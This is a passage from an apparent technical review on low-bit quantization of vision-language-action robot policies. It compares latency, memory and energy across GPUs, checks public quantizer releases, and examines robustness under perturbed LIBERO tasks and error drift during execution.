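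The ceiling of 1.09 is low partly because the software is slow. Compiling the unquantized policy, which combines many small GPU operations and removes most of the launch overhead, shortened the call from 124 ms to 32 ms in a separate measurement. If the backbone layers still take 11 ms after compilation, they make up about a third of the call, and the ceiling rises to about 1.5.

Other policies have different bottlenecks. OpenVLA-OFT spends 76% of its GPU time in a language model that processes about 600 tokens in one compute-bound pass. UniVLA spends 88% in a language model that generates one token at a time, which makes it the best candidate of the four policies for weight-only quantization. But Bukhari and colleagues only simulated quantization for UniVLA, so they could not measure a speed-up.

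### Less memory, but rarely less time

In the LoopQ benchmark, Bukhari and colleagues ran truly quantized versions of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT on three GPUs. On the H100, using a 4-bit backbone cut peak memory from 7.0 GiB to 3.0–3.5 GiB for π0.5 and from 15.6 GiB to 5.4–6.5 GiB for OpenVLA-OFT. Memory fell by less than three quarters because the action head and the policy's working memory stayed at 16 bits.

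The speed results depend on the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU. One type expands the 4-bit weights to 16 bits on every call before multiplying. Another rounds the activations to 8 bits and multiplies integers. The table gives milliseconds per call, with RTN as the 4-bit method. Each policy's 16-bit and 4-bit versions ran on the same engine, except in the PyTorch rows.

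| Policy and software | H100 | L4 | Jetson AGX Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 16-bit | 67 | 167 | 186 |
| π0.5, 4-bit, expanded to 16 bits | 83 | 189 | 213 |
| π0.5, 4-bit, integer kernels | 89 | 154 | 247 |
| π0.5, 16-bit, compiled PyTorch | 32 | 158 | 126 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 16-bit | 77 | 286 | 255 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 4-bit, expanded to 16 bits | 103 | 352 | 341 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 4-bit, integer kernels | – | 247 | 446 |
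| OpenVLA-OFT, 16-bit, PyTorch | 59 | 218 | 182 |

Only the L4, a small data-center GPU, ran any quantized policy faster than the 16-bit version on the same engine. Integer kernels on the L4 cut inference time by 4% to 14% across the 4-bit methods. Most of this gain disappears against faster 16-bit software. For example, OpenVLA-OFT took 247 ms at 4 bits but 218 ms in ordinary 16-bit PyTorch.

The engine affected speed more than the quantizer did. In LIBERO runs on the H100, the same 16-bit π0.5 took 47 ms per call in compiled PyTorch, 81 ms in the benchmark's engine and 99 ms in ActQuant's. The kernel can make an even larger difference. With the same 4-bit AWQ weights, a policy took 1.12, 1.26 or 6.8 times as long as the 16-bit version, depending on the kernel.

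Bukhari and colleagues suggest that the L4 gained because its memory is slow. Its ridge is about 403 operations per byte, while π0.5's backbone performs about 350 in their engine, so the backbone is memory-bound. By that reasoning, Thor should gain even more, because the specifications that Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) list for it in *VLA-HWBench* imply a ridge of about 945. Thor's slowdown probably comes from kernels that suit it poorly, since Xu, Tan and colleagues made π0.5 faster at low precision on Thor with a different engine.

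Slower calls also used more energy. On the H100, π0.5 used 13.8 joules per call at 16 bits and 15.5 to 17.5 at 4 bits with either type of kernel in the table. On Thor, the GPU used 202 joules per simulated task at 16 bits and 220 to 246 with 4-bit weights expanded to 16 bits. Only the integer kernels on the L4 saved energy, using about 11 joules per call instead of 11.8.

### What four public releases allow others to check

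In October 2026, Bukhari and colleagues examined the released code and models of four quantization methods for VLAs. Three of the releases only simulate quantization. They round the numbers but store and multiply them in floating point, so nobody can use them to measure memory savings or speed-ups.

- **ActQuant** is the exception. Its files contain real low-bit weights, and Bukhari and colleagues reproduced its LIBERO success rates. But the quantized π0.5 took 1.25 to 1.37 times as long as the 16-bit version on ActQuant's own engine. Its developers had reported a speed-up of up to 1.5 times by comparing a quantized OpenVLA in their engine with OpenVLA in PyTorch.
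- **QuantVLA** comes with code for GR00T only. The simulation raised GR00T N1.5's memory use from 6.1 to 10.5 gibibytes and nearly doubled the time per call.
- **QVLA**'s code needed repairs before it would run on OpenVLA-OFT. It also estimates each channel's importance differently from the published method and does not reproduce the published results.
- **HoloQ-VLA**'s published models are in 16-bit format and come without a 4-bit kernel. The π0.5 release quantizes 252 layers, compared with 414 in the paper. Bukhari and colleagues inspected this release but did not run it.

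### Studies that measured faster policies

*FoldQuantVLA* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) quantizes the language backbone and the action head to W4A4. Like HoloQ-VLA, it rotates activations to spread out outliers, but it gives each token its own step size. Custom extensions to TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference engine, then multiply the 4-bit integers directly. Integer arithmetic raises *P* as well as shrinking *W*, so it can also speed up compute-bound layers.

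On the Jetson AGX Orin, Thor's predecessor, Ho and colleagues timed π0.5 and three versions of GR00T, quantized to W4A4 and compiled with TensorRT. These policies ran 2.24 to 5.01 times as fast as in uncompiled PyTorch, but compilation alone accounted for 83% to 92% of the time saved. W4A4 was 1.20 to 1.33 times as fast as the unquantized policies compiled with TensorRT. GR00T N1.7, for example, took 146 ms per call unquantized and 119 ms at W4A4. A W4A16 version made with AWQ was slower than the compiled, unquantized version for all four policies, which agrees with the LoopQ benchmark's results for weight-only quantization.

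Low precision saved less memory than the reduction in bit width would suggest. For GR00T N1.6, weight storage fell from 3.8 to 1.0 gigabytes, but total memory use fell by only 26%.

Ho and colleagues ran these engines on two physical robot arms with GR00T N1.7, for 80 attempts per version over four tasks. The compiled 16-bit policy succeeded in 90.0% of attempts and W4A4 in 80.0%. Raising two sensitive types of layer in the backbone to 8 bits brought success to 92.5% and added 1 ms per call, though the same change added 31 ms on π0.5. The AWQ version stacked blocks in 8 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 for the compiled 16-bit policy. An 8-bit SmoothQuant version did so in 6, and the researchers stopped testing it because its jerky motion could have damaged the arm.

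In *Quantizing in the Loop*, Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026) present the LoopQ quantizer, which is unrelated to the LoopQ benchmark. It stores the weights of both the backbone and the action head in 2 bits. They timed π0.5 on an RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation GPU. LoopQ's software can expand the weights once, when the policy loads, or every time it uses them.

| Version of π0.5 | Memory | Time per chunk |
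|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 6.65 GB | 81.6 ms |
| 2-bit weights, floating-point activations, expanded once | 6.16 GB | 82.1 ms |
| 2-bit weights, floating-point activations, expanded at each use | 1.99 GB | 133.1 ms |
| 2-bit weights, 8-bit activations, expanded once | 3.72 GB | 74.6 ms |
| 2-bit weights, 8-bit activations, expanded at each use | 1.92 GB | 79.8 ms |

The policy ran faster only when the activations were also at low precision. In the fastest version, the backbone's pass dropped from 51.8 to 38.2 ms, but the whole call shortened by only 7 ms, so the rest of the call, mostly the action expert, seems to have slowed down. For Thor, Chen and colleagues report the same memory saving, from 6.65 to 3.72 gigabytes, but no timings.

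Xu, Tan and colleagues timed low-precision policies on Thor, adding one optimization at a time. For π0.5, compiling sped up the model 2.5 times, a specialized engine another 1.8 times and lower precision another 1.6 times. For GR00T N1.7, the factors were 1.02, 1.4 and 1.8. The specialized engine fuses kernels, so the GPU does several operations without writing intermediate results back to memory. With 4-bit weights, the engine supports only these two of the 18 models they tested.

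### Why the results differ

First, the researchers quantized different layers. Bukhari and colleagues quantized π0.5's backbone but left its action expert at 16 bits, while Ho and colleagues and Chen and colleagues quantized both parts. The two parts can respond differently. In *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 2- to 4-bit weights helped GR00T N1.6's action head run 3.9 times as fast on a specialized chip design as the 16-bit head did on Thor, but the compute-bound backbone, with 8-bit weights and inputs, took 1.2 times as long.

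Quantizing activations also matters, because compute-bound layers gain only from faster arithmetic, but it does not guarantee a speed-up. The LoopQ benchmark's integer kernels used 8-bit activations and were the slowest option on Thor. Ho and colleagues cite a reported speed-up of only 1.03 times for HoloQ-VLA with 4-bit arithmetic in both parts of π0.5. Kernel quality probably explains much of the remaining disagreement.

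The reported speed-up depends most on the baseline. *ActTune* (2026) reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 2.0 times over the original 16-bit software, but these include gains from other software optimizations. *vla.cpp* (2026) compared two versions of GR00T N1.7 on the same engine and the same consumer GPU, an RTX 3060, and found that 4-bit weights gave a speed-up of only 1.08 to 1.14 times. A developer who has not yet compiled the policy will usually gain more speed from compiling it than from quantizing it.

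### Why late actions are a distribution shift

At 50 targets a second, a policy call of 126 ms, the fastest for π0.5 on Thor in the LoopQ benchmark, spans six control steps. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, define the inference delay as

*d* = ⌊*δ* / Δ*t*⌋,

where *δ* is the time needed to generate a chunk and Δ*t* is the length of a control step. Under synchronous execution, the robot finishes its actions and then waits *d* steps for the next chunk. The pauses slow the task and change how the arm moves, so the policy meets motion that its demonstrations did not contain.

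Asynchronous execution avoids the pauses by starting the next call while the robot is still executing the current chunk. But the new chunk is based on an observation that is *d* steps old, and it may not fit the current motion. If the old chunk moves the arm over an obstacle and the new one moves it underneath, switching between them makes the arm jerk, which is also unlike the training data. Averaging the two chunks could send the arm into the obstacle.

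Black, Galliker and Levine's solution is real-time chunking. The robot will carry out the next *d* actions of the old chunk while the policy generates a new one, so the method freezes those actions and generates the rest to fit them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. At each flow-matching step, a correction pulls the new chunk toward the old one. The pull is strongest for the frozen actions, weakens over the rest of the overlap and is zero after the old chunk ends. The delay can be at most half a chunk, since the robot needs enough old actions to carry out while it waits.

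The method requires no retraining. In tests with π0.5 on six physical two-armed tasks, the robot could still light a match with delays above 300 ms. In that task, it completed the same motion 20% faster than with synchronous execution.

Real-time chunking has to calculate how changes in the noisy actions affect the finished chunk, which takes extra time. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Leap-VLA*, replace this calculation with a simple blend at each step:

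*x̂* + *w* ⊙ (*ℓ* − *x̂*).

Here *x̂* is the predicted new chunk, *ℓ* holds the leftover actions of the old one, and *w* falls from 1 for frozen actions to 0. In simulation, the first movement of an uncorrected chunk was on average 1.9 times as large as the movements within chunks. Real-time chunking reduced this ratio to 1.19, and the blend reduced it to 1.04.

A robot can move smoothly while acting on outdated information. Yang and colleagues' policy runs its backbone only occasionally and reuses the result while the action head receives fresh images, which cuts the wait for a chunk of actions from 73.9 to 26.7 ms. When they refreshed the backbone's output every two seconds, a policy trained without delays succeeded in 61.4% of LIBERO-Spatial attempts, compared with 97.5% at its normal refresh rate. Training on delayed data raised this to 91.8%. Telling the policy how old the information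 was, and hiding parts of old images during training, raised it to 95.5%. Most of the loss therefore came from training the policy without the delays it faced in use.

Delays on a real robot also vary. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) lists network jitter, GPU scheduling and queued commands among the causes. Real-time chunking predicts the next delay from recent ones, so the output of an unusually slow call can still arrive too late.

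Quantization can shorten the delay, but usually not by much. Ho and colleagues saved 27 ms on GR00T N1.7, which is little more than one control step at 50 targets a second. If the robot already keeps moving during inference through asynchronous execution, the shorter delay only means that its actions are based on a slightly newer observation. Saving memory is then likely the better reason to quantize.

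## Does low precision make policies more fragile under changed conditions?

Low precision can make policies more fragile, but mostly when the rounding is coarse. In simulation, 8-bit weights add no measurable loss under changed conditions, and ordinary 4-bit weights add almost none for most policies. Some 4-bit methods designed for robots lose several points more under changed conditions than on the standard LIBERO test, and this extra loss is common at 2 or 3 bits.

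### Comparing two policies task by task

Full-precision policies fail on many LIBERO-Plus tasks, so quantization may not be the cause when a quantized policy fails on a perturbed task. To isolate the effect of quantization, Bukhari and colleagues ran each quantized policy and its full-precision version on the same perturbed tasks, using the same inference engine, and compared the outcomes task by task.

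McNemar's test compares the quantized and unquantized versions using only the tasks that one completes and the other fails, because tasks with the same outcome can't show which version is better. If quantization made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favor either version. The test measures how far the actual split is from even.

Suppose that of 2,016 tasks, the full-precision policy alone completes 110 and the quantized policy alone completes 64. The net loss is 46 tasks, or 2.3 percentage points. The test statistic is

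(110 − 64)² / (110 + 64) = 12.2,

and chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in a thousand times. The same net loss would be much weaker evidence if more outcomes had changed. With 500 tasks going one way and 454 the other, the statistic would be only 2.2, a value that chance would exceed about one time in seven.

Pairing also makes small losses easier to detect. In the example, the standard error of the difference is about 0.65 points. If each version had attempted its own random sample of 2,016 tasks, with success rates near 82%, the standard error would have been about 1.2 points, and a loss of 2.3 points could have been mistaken for chance variation.

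The counts in this example are invented, since Bukhari and colleagues publish net changes rather than the number of tasks that switched each way. Some outcomes switch even when precision stays the same. When Bukhari and colleagues ran identical files on three different GPUs, 90% to 99% of the outcomes agreed. Accidental switches should go both ways about equally often, so they make the test less sensitive but don't bias it.

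### Results of the LoopQ benchmark

The LoopQ benchmark covers four policies and more than 180,000 simulated attempts. On LIBERO-Plus, most comparisons use 2,016 tasks (72 for each kind of perturbation in each suite), but those for UniVLA use 5,014. The table shows changes in success rate, in percentage points, relative to the full-precision version on the same engine. "Generic" means RTN, AWQ and GPTQ.

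| Policy | Quantization | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8-bit RTN | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| π0.5 | 4-bit generic | +0.4 to +0.6 | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| π0.5 | 4-bit ActQuant | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π0.5 | 3-bit ActQuant | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| π0.5 | 3-bit RTN | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8-bit RTN | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4-bit generic | −0.3 to +0.6 | −1.3 to +0.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4-bit ActQuant | −1.3 | −4.9 |
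| OpenVLA-OFT | 3-bit ActQuant | −1.7 | −8.4 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 8-bit RTN | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 4-bit generic | −0.3 to +0.3 | −0.6 to +0.2 |
| GR00T N1.5 | QuantVLA (W4A8) | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA | 8-bit RTN | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| UniVLA | 4-bit generic | −0.7 to +1.5 | −4.3 to −1.5 |

No policy lost measurable robustness with 8-bit weights, and only UniVLA did with generic 4-bit weights, although the paired tests could miss a real loss of up to about 2 points. AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample inputs to choose the rounding, were not significantly more robust than RTN on any policy, and AWQ did 2.4 points worse than RTN on UniVLA.

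In the table, ActQuant and QuantVLA, which were designed for robots, seem to make policies fragile, but they also round activations to 8 bits, while the generic 4-bit versions of π0.5, GR00T and OpenVLA-OFT keep them at 16. When Bukhari and colleagues ran plain RTN at 3 bits with 8-bit activations on ActQuant's engine, it lost about as much as ActQuant. Activation precision may therefore matter more than the method's design, though the benchmark can't separate the two.

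QuantVLA's released code also sets the activation step sizes from the first request it receives and then keeps them. Step sizes that suit the first camera image may suit later ones poorly, especially if conditions change, but the benchmark did not isolate this effect either.

UniVLA's losses may be related to its use of action tokens. A small rounding error shifts a continuous action only slightly, but it can replace one token with a quite different one, which affects later tokens.

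### Which tasks suffer

Most of the losses grow as the tasks get harder. The next table gives the change in success, in percentage points, at each LIBERO-Plus difficulty level. Level 1 contains the tasks that models most often complete.

| Policy and quantization | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA | +1.8 | −0.2 | −4.0 | −5.0 | −12.4 |
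| π0.5, 4-bit ActQuant | +0.6 | −1.2 | −3.5 | −4.4 | −3.1 |
| π0.5, 3-bit ActQuant | −0.3 | −3.2 | −8.4 | −7.3 | −6.7 |
| π0.5, 4-bit RTN | −1.8 | +0.2 | +1.1 | +2.1 | −0.7 |
| UniVLA, 4-bit AWQ | −7.0 | −5.7 | −1.2 | −3.7 | −4.6 |
| UniVLA, 4-bit RTN | −5.5 | −3.0 | −1.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |

QuantVLA and ActQuant lower scores little or not at all at level 1, but by several points from level 3 on. UniVLA, by contrast, loses the most on the easiest tasks.

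The loss from low precision also depends on the kind of perturbation. QuantVLA lowered GR00T's score by 10.8 points when the camera moved and by 6.6 when the instruction changed. ActQuant's 4-bit version lost 6.2 points under each of these changes, and its 3-bit version also lost 10.1 under image noise. QuantVLA scored 4.9 points higher than full precision when objects were rearranged, but that gain is too small to rule out chance.

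Bukhari and colleagues made 56 comparisons for generic methods on π0.5 and GR00T, broken down by kind of perturbation, and 3 were statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, about 3 would be significant by chance alone. UniVLA again did worse, losing 8.6 points with AWQ when the lighting changed. When the camera moved, its success rate had little room to fall because it was only 5% at full precision.

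On GR00T, QuantVLA lost 12.3 points on the Goal suite and 4.5 on Object, with no loss on the other suites. Goal tasks depend most on the instruction, so rounding may have made it harder for the policy to select the right task. This would also be consistent with the loss under rewritten instructions.

### A second study finds a larger gap

Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Distill*, report that quantization consistently makes policies less robust. They tested three quantizers designed for robots and proposed a way to repair the damage. Each pair of figures in the table gives the success rate at full precision and after quantization, averaged over three runs.

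| Policy and quantizer | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA (W4A8) | 84.8% → 85.3% | 75.7% → 66.4% |
| π0.5, QuantVLA (W4A8) | 97.4% → 95.6% | 94.6% → 90.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, HoloQ-VLA (W4A4) | 84.8% → 84.4% | 75.7% → 73.9% |
| π0.5, HoloQ-VLA (W4A4) | 97.5% → 97.8% | 94.5% → 91.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, QVLA (mixed weights) | 80.6% → 68.4% | 74.2% → 63.6% |

The policy in the last row lost even more on standard LIBERO than under changed conditions, so its result is not evidence that low precision makes policies more fragile when conditions change. The full-precision OpenVLA-OFT also scored far below its usual 97%. This might be because the robot executed only the first action of each chunk before the policy received a new observation. The problems with QVLA's released code may have added to the low-precision policy's loss.

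The paper contains three different pairs of figures for GR00T with QuantVLA. One pair, a drop from 75.7% to 66.4%, is the average of three runs with 560 attempts each. The other two, drops from 80.0% to 65.4% and from 81.6% to 66.4%, have no stated sample size. Each of these last four percentages corresponds to a whole number of successes in 560 attempts, so they probably come from single runs.

The choice of run matters because the full-precision results varied widely. Their average and standard deviation (7.3 points) fit runs of 80.0%, 79.8% and 67.3%, the last of which is barely above the quantized policy's average. Random variation over 560 independent attempts would give a standard deviation of only about 1.8 points, and Ruan and colleagues kept the tasks and starting states fixed, so something else may have differed between the runs.

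The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ruan and colleagues tested no generic quantizer, so their study has no counterpart to the configurations that did well in the LoopQ benchmark. Only one combination appears in both studies, GR00T N1.5 with QuantVLA, and both found a loss that does not appear on standard LIBERO. With a moved camera, both measured a loss of 10.8 points.

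The overall losses for that combination were 4.2 and 9.3 points. The smaller estimate is more reliable because it comes from 2,016 different tasks and a paired test. Ruan and colleagues, who reported the larger estimate, repeated 560 tasks and matched them across policies but did not run a paired test of the gap. Given the spread between their runs, the standard error of their estimate is about 4.3 points, so the difference between the studies could easily be due to chance.

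The results for π0.5 are steadier. It lost 4.3 points with QuantVLA and 2.9 with HoloQ-VLA, and the three runs behind each average differed by well under a point on average. This is good evidence that W4A8 and W4A4 can reduce robustness on the 560 tasks tested, though a different selection of tasks might give a different figure.

### Larger losses for OpenVLA-OFT in VLAQuantBench

VLAQuantBench also seems to contradict the LoopQ benchmark. In VLAQuantBench, Xu and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded less often on standard LIBERO with 4-bit weights alone and usually failed at W4A8. In the LoopQ benchmark, generic 4-bit versions of the same policy stayed within 1.3 points of full precision, even on perturbed tasks.

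Bukhari and colleagues rounded only the backbone in their OpenVLA-OFT tests, while VLAQuantBench also rounded the action head, including the fragile last layer that caused the W4A8 failures. That layer also explains the failures at 3 bits, and it probably explains the smaller loss with 4-bit weights alone. VLAQuantBench has no perturbed tasks, so none of these losses was measured under changed conditions.

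### Hidden losses at 2 bits

The clearest example of a loss that doesn't show up on LIBERO comes from 2-bit weights. To evaluate the LoopQ quantizer, Chen and colleagues ran every version of a policy on the same 1,000 LIBERO-Plus tasks, half with a moved camera and half with a new starting pose, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They quantized all linear layers in the backbone and action head. The table shows success rates for π0.5.

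| Weights | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 96.4% | 76.5% |
| LoopQ quantizer, 2 bits | 97.6% | 74.9% |
| QTIP, 2 bits | 97.6% | 72.6% |
| VPTQ, 2 bits | 97.0% | 68.5% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 96.3% | 66.2% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 95.8% | 63.9% |
| GPTQ, 2 bits | 70.0% | 39.3% |
| AWQ, 2 bits | 51.5% | 15.4% |

QTIP, VPTQ, QuIP# and AQLM come from work on language models. They encode several weights together instead of rounding each one separately, which preserves more information at very low precision. On standard LIBERO, all four look as good as full precision. Under perturbation they lose 4 to 13 points, and on GR00T N1.7 they lose 6 to 22 points.

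These methods aren't specific to robots and don't quantize activations, so coarse weights alone are enough to cause a hidden loss. GPTQ and AWQ held up well at 4 bits but fail even on the standard test at 2 bits.

### Do the two changes compound?

Bukhari and colleagues write that quantization error and distribution shift "seem to compound". One way to test this is to use Fei and colleagues' measure for pairs of perturbations, which compares the combined effect with the effect expected if the two were independent.

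On standard LIBERO, QuantVLA preserved 99.8% of GR00T's successes. At full precision, GR00T kept 84.1% of its successes when the tasks were perturbed. If quantization and perturbation had independent effects, the quantized policy would have succeeded in 78.0% of the perturbed tasks, but it succeeded in 74.0%. By the same calculation, every loss of more than 2 points in the LoopQ benchmark is larger than independence would predict.

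This measure favors the claim because policies score close to 100% on standard LIBERO. Comparing relative increases in failure rate gives a different answer for some methods. At 3 bits, ActQuant raised π0.5's failure rate on standard LIBERO from 3.0% to 5.5%, an increase of 2.5 percentage points, or 83%. Under the perturbations in LIBERO-Plus, the failure rate rose from 17.1% to 22.4%, which is a larger increase in percentage points (5.3) but a smaller relative increase (31%).

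QuantVLA on GR00T did more harm under changed conditions by either measure. It raised the failure rate by about 3% on standard LIBERO and 19% on LIBERO-Plus. The 2-bit VPTQ version of π0.5 is a stronger example, since it failed slightly less often than full precision on the standard tasks but about a third more often on the perturbed ones. Low precision and changed conditions therefore sometimes worsen each other's effects, but part of the apparent interaction arises because standard LIBERO is too easy to reveal moderate damage.

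### Does rounding flip uncertain decisions?

Bukhari and colleagues suggest that an error that is harmless on easy inputs can flip a decision the policy was already unsure about. Suppose a policy scores two possible movements at 2.00 and 1.20. A rounding error of 0.10 in either score doesn't change which movement it chooses. If the scores are 2.00 and 1.95, the same error can make it choose the wrong one. An unfamiliar camera view could bring the scores this close together.

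Some evidence suggests that low precision makes policies more fragile under changed conditions. QuantVLA did not reduce GR00T's success rate at difficulty levels 1 and 2, where the full-precision model succeeded in about 87% of attempts. The largest drop was at level 5, where the full-precision model succeeded in 56% of attempts and so presumably had more close calls. The engine comparison is consistent with this pattern. An unquantized π0.5 file scored 3.7 points lower on one engine than on another under perturbation, though the two engines did about equally well on standard LIBERO.

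Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that uncertainty is the main factor, which predicts the greatest losses where success rates are middling. UniVLA lost 5.5 points with 4-bit RTN at level 1, where it succeeded in 80% of attempts at full precision, but lost nothing at level 4, where it succeeded in 45%. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in about 63% of attempts with a moved camera and 34% with a new starting pose, and quantization barely changed either figure in the simulated tests. GR00T lost 5.6 points with QuantVLA under new lighting, where it succeeded in 95% of attempts at full precision.

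The size of the rounding error does not reliably predict how much performance a policy loses under changed conditions either. On held-out camera frames, ActQuant at 4 bits and AWQ changed π0.5's actions by similar amounts, 3.3% and 3.6%. On LIBERO-Plus, however, π0.5 lost 2.3 points with ActQuant and had no measurable loss with AWQ. The two ran on different engines, which weakens the comparison.

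None of this refutes the explanation, because a success rate is a poor measure of uncertainty. A policy that completes half of its tasks might complete the same half every time, without coming close to a different outcome on any task. Bukhari and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would involve running the full-precision policy several times on each task, then checking whether quantization mainly changes the outcome of tasks that the policy sometimes completes and sometimes fails.

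The rounding error itself may also grow on unfamiliar images, particularly if the quantizer chose its steps from ordinary ones. Choosing steps from ordinary images can't be the full explanation, since 3-bit RTN uses no sample images and still lost 4.8 points. Chen and colleagues instead blame small errors that gradually carry the robot into situations the quantizer was not set up for. Uncertain decisions are a plausible partial cause for QuantVLA and ActQuant, but they don't explain why UniVLA degrades most on easy tasks.

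### Evidence from physical robots

No known physical-robot trial deliberately combines low precision with changed conditions. The closest experiments either change the conditions in simulation or use a physical robot but change only the precision.

In *Saliency-Aware Quantized Imitation Learning for Efficient Robotic Control*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained OpenVLA to work with 4-bit weights and tested it in simulation with dimmer light and reworded instructions. The 4-bit and full-precision policies each succeeded in 118 of 200 attempts across four wordings of one task. At 60% brightness, the 4-bit policy succeeded in 48.8% of attempts and the full-precision policy in 49.5%.

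These changes were too mild to be a demanding test. Dimming the light lowered the full-precision policy's success by only about a point, so the shift had little effect for quantization to worsen. On a physical UR5 arm, Park and colleagues varied only the precision. The full-precision policy succeeded in 71 of 90 attempts, the retrained 4-bit policy in 69, and a 4-bit policy without retraining in 60.

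Chen and colleagues also ran 2-bit versions of π0.5 on a physical AgileX Piper arm, with 75 attempts per version and no added perturbation. The full-precision policy succeeded 59 times, the LoopQ quantizer 58, QTIP 49 and QuIP# 31. QTIP and QuIP# did worse than full precision on the arm even though both had matched it on standard LIBERO. The ranking was the same as on LIBERO-Plus. But the LoopQ quantizer had an advantage because Chen and colleagues had prepared it with recordings of the quantized policy running on that arm.

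Bit widths chosen in simulation can also fail on a physical robot. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantize by Doing*, searched for the lowest precision at which a policy still succeeded in short simulated runs. For π0.5, the search selected 4-bit weights and activations averaging 5.74 bits. The quantized policy averaged 96.2% on LIBERO, compared with 96.8% at full precision. They then trained π0.5 for a Franka arm and applied the same bit widths. The full-precision policy succeeded in all six attempts, and the quantized one failed in all six.

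X-VLA did not have this problem. With bit widths chosen in the same way, it succeeded in 13 of 30 attempts on the arm, compared with 11 at full precision. The bit widths that worked for the simulated version of π0.5 did not work for the version on the arm, which had different weights and received different images. This failure is not quite a test of fragility under distribution shift, because the researchers had trained the policy for that arm.

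## Why does rounding error grow during a task, and can it be repaired?

Rounding error grows when a slightly wrong action takes the robot into a situation where the quantized policy is less accurate, which makes the next action worse. In simulation, repairs for low-bit policies recover much of the lost success rate. But part of the recovery comes from fixing errors that were present from the first step, and one repair was tested on the same tasks used to train it.

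### Quantization drift

Errors compound in any imitation policy, at any precision. Chen and colleagues, who developed the LoopQ quantizer, argue that very coarse rounding adds to the problem. A 2-bit policy acts slightly differently from the original, so the robot reaches states missing from the sample data used to calibrate the quantizer. The rounded network is less accurate in those states, so the robot strays further. They call this feedback loop "quantization drift".

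The argument depends on how quantizers such as GPTQ choose the rounded weights. For each layer, they try to minimize

tr(Δ*W* *H* Δ*W*<sup>⊤</sup>), with *H* = E[*xx*<sup>⊤</sup>],

where Δ*W* is the change that rounding makes to the weights and *x* is an input to the layer. The expression equals the average squared change in the layer's output over the sample inputs, which normally come from human demonstrations. At 2 bits, a quantizer can't avoid large changes to some weights. If the demonstrations never use a certain direction of the input, *H* is zero in that direction and a change there costs nothing, so that is where the quantizer puts the error.

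Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and weights (0.50, 0.80), and the storage format allows only two ways to round the pair.

| Rounded weights | Error on input (1, 0) | Error on input (1, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | 0 | −0.12 |
| (0.55, 0.80) | +0.05 | +0.05 |

If every demonstration gives the input (1, 0), the objective is 0 for the first option and 0.0025 for the second. The quantizer picks the first, which causes no error until the robot strays and the layer receives (1, 0.4). If half of the sample inputs had been (1, 0.4), the objective would have been 0.0072 for the first option and still 0.0025 for the second. The quantizer would then have picked the second, which has a small error on both inputs but avoids the larger error off the usual path.

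A common precaution is to add a small constant to the diagonal of *H*, which adds the same penalty for errors in every direction. This gives some protection against unfamiliar inputs, but it uses precision on directions the robot will never encounter.

Chen and colleagues contrast robots with language models, whose inputs in use resemble their calibration text. But a language model also reads its own output, which weakens the contrast. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes low-bit language models whose long chains of reasoning break down in much the same way, and repairs them by training on text that the quantized model generated.

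### Does the error really grow?

Chen and colleagues compared the inputs each layer receives from demonstrations with those it receives in use. They divided the difference among lighting changes, geometric changes and the states that the 2-bit policy reaches through its own actions. The policy's own actions accounted for 45% of the difference in the language model, 51% in the vision encoder and up to 83% in parts of the action head. The 2-bit policy's actions therefore lead it to unfamiliar inputs, but this doesn't establish that those inputs cause its failures.

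Akbari and colleagues, who developed ActQuant, measured more directly how the error grew. They ran policies with 2.5-bit backbones on LIBERO-Goal and, at every state, computed the action the full-precision policy would have taken. The table shows the typical distance between the two actions over 50 runs for each method.

| Policy calls since the start | ActQuant | RTN |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.076 | 0.086 |
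| 10–19 | 0.102 | 0.147 |
| 30 or more | 0.116 | 0.131 |

The two policies started almost equally accurate, yet ActQuant completed 38 of the 50 runs and RTN only 6. By the middle of a run, RTN's error had grown by 71% and ActQuant's by 34%. RTN only appears to improve late in the run because most of its runs had failed by then and the better ones remained.

This is consistent with drift but doesn't quite prove it. The middle of a task often involves grasping, and rounding might cause larger errors there even if the robot had not strayed. Running the quantized policy on images from successful full-precision runs would separate the two effects, since any remaining growth in error would come from the task itself.

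In *DyQ-VLA*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) disturbed a robot by equal amounts in repeated runs and found that the resulting error could grow, shrink or persist, depending on the step. Errors in position varied widely around a stable average, while errors in rotation built up gradually in one direction. Quantization made the position errors more variable but barely changed the rotation errors, so the drift in rotation seems to come mostly from the original policy.

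Whether an error will grow is partly predictable. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026), a network used camera images and joint readings to predict whether a small action error would grow or fade. Given one state where errors grow and one where they fade, it correctly picked the one where they grow 63% to 94% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. It was much worse at predicting how fast errors would grow.

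A policy can also correct fairly large errors under familiar conditions. On a few recorded frames, Bukhari and colleagues found that QuantVLA changed GR00T N1.5's actions by 15%, 9 to 30 times as much as generic 4-bit methods did. Yet the quantized policy's success fell only on LIBERO-Plus, where it was presumably less able to correct the errors.

Not every low-bit failure involves drift. In the replay test by Xu, Jin and colleagues, some W4A4 versions of π0.5 were already wrong before the robot moved.

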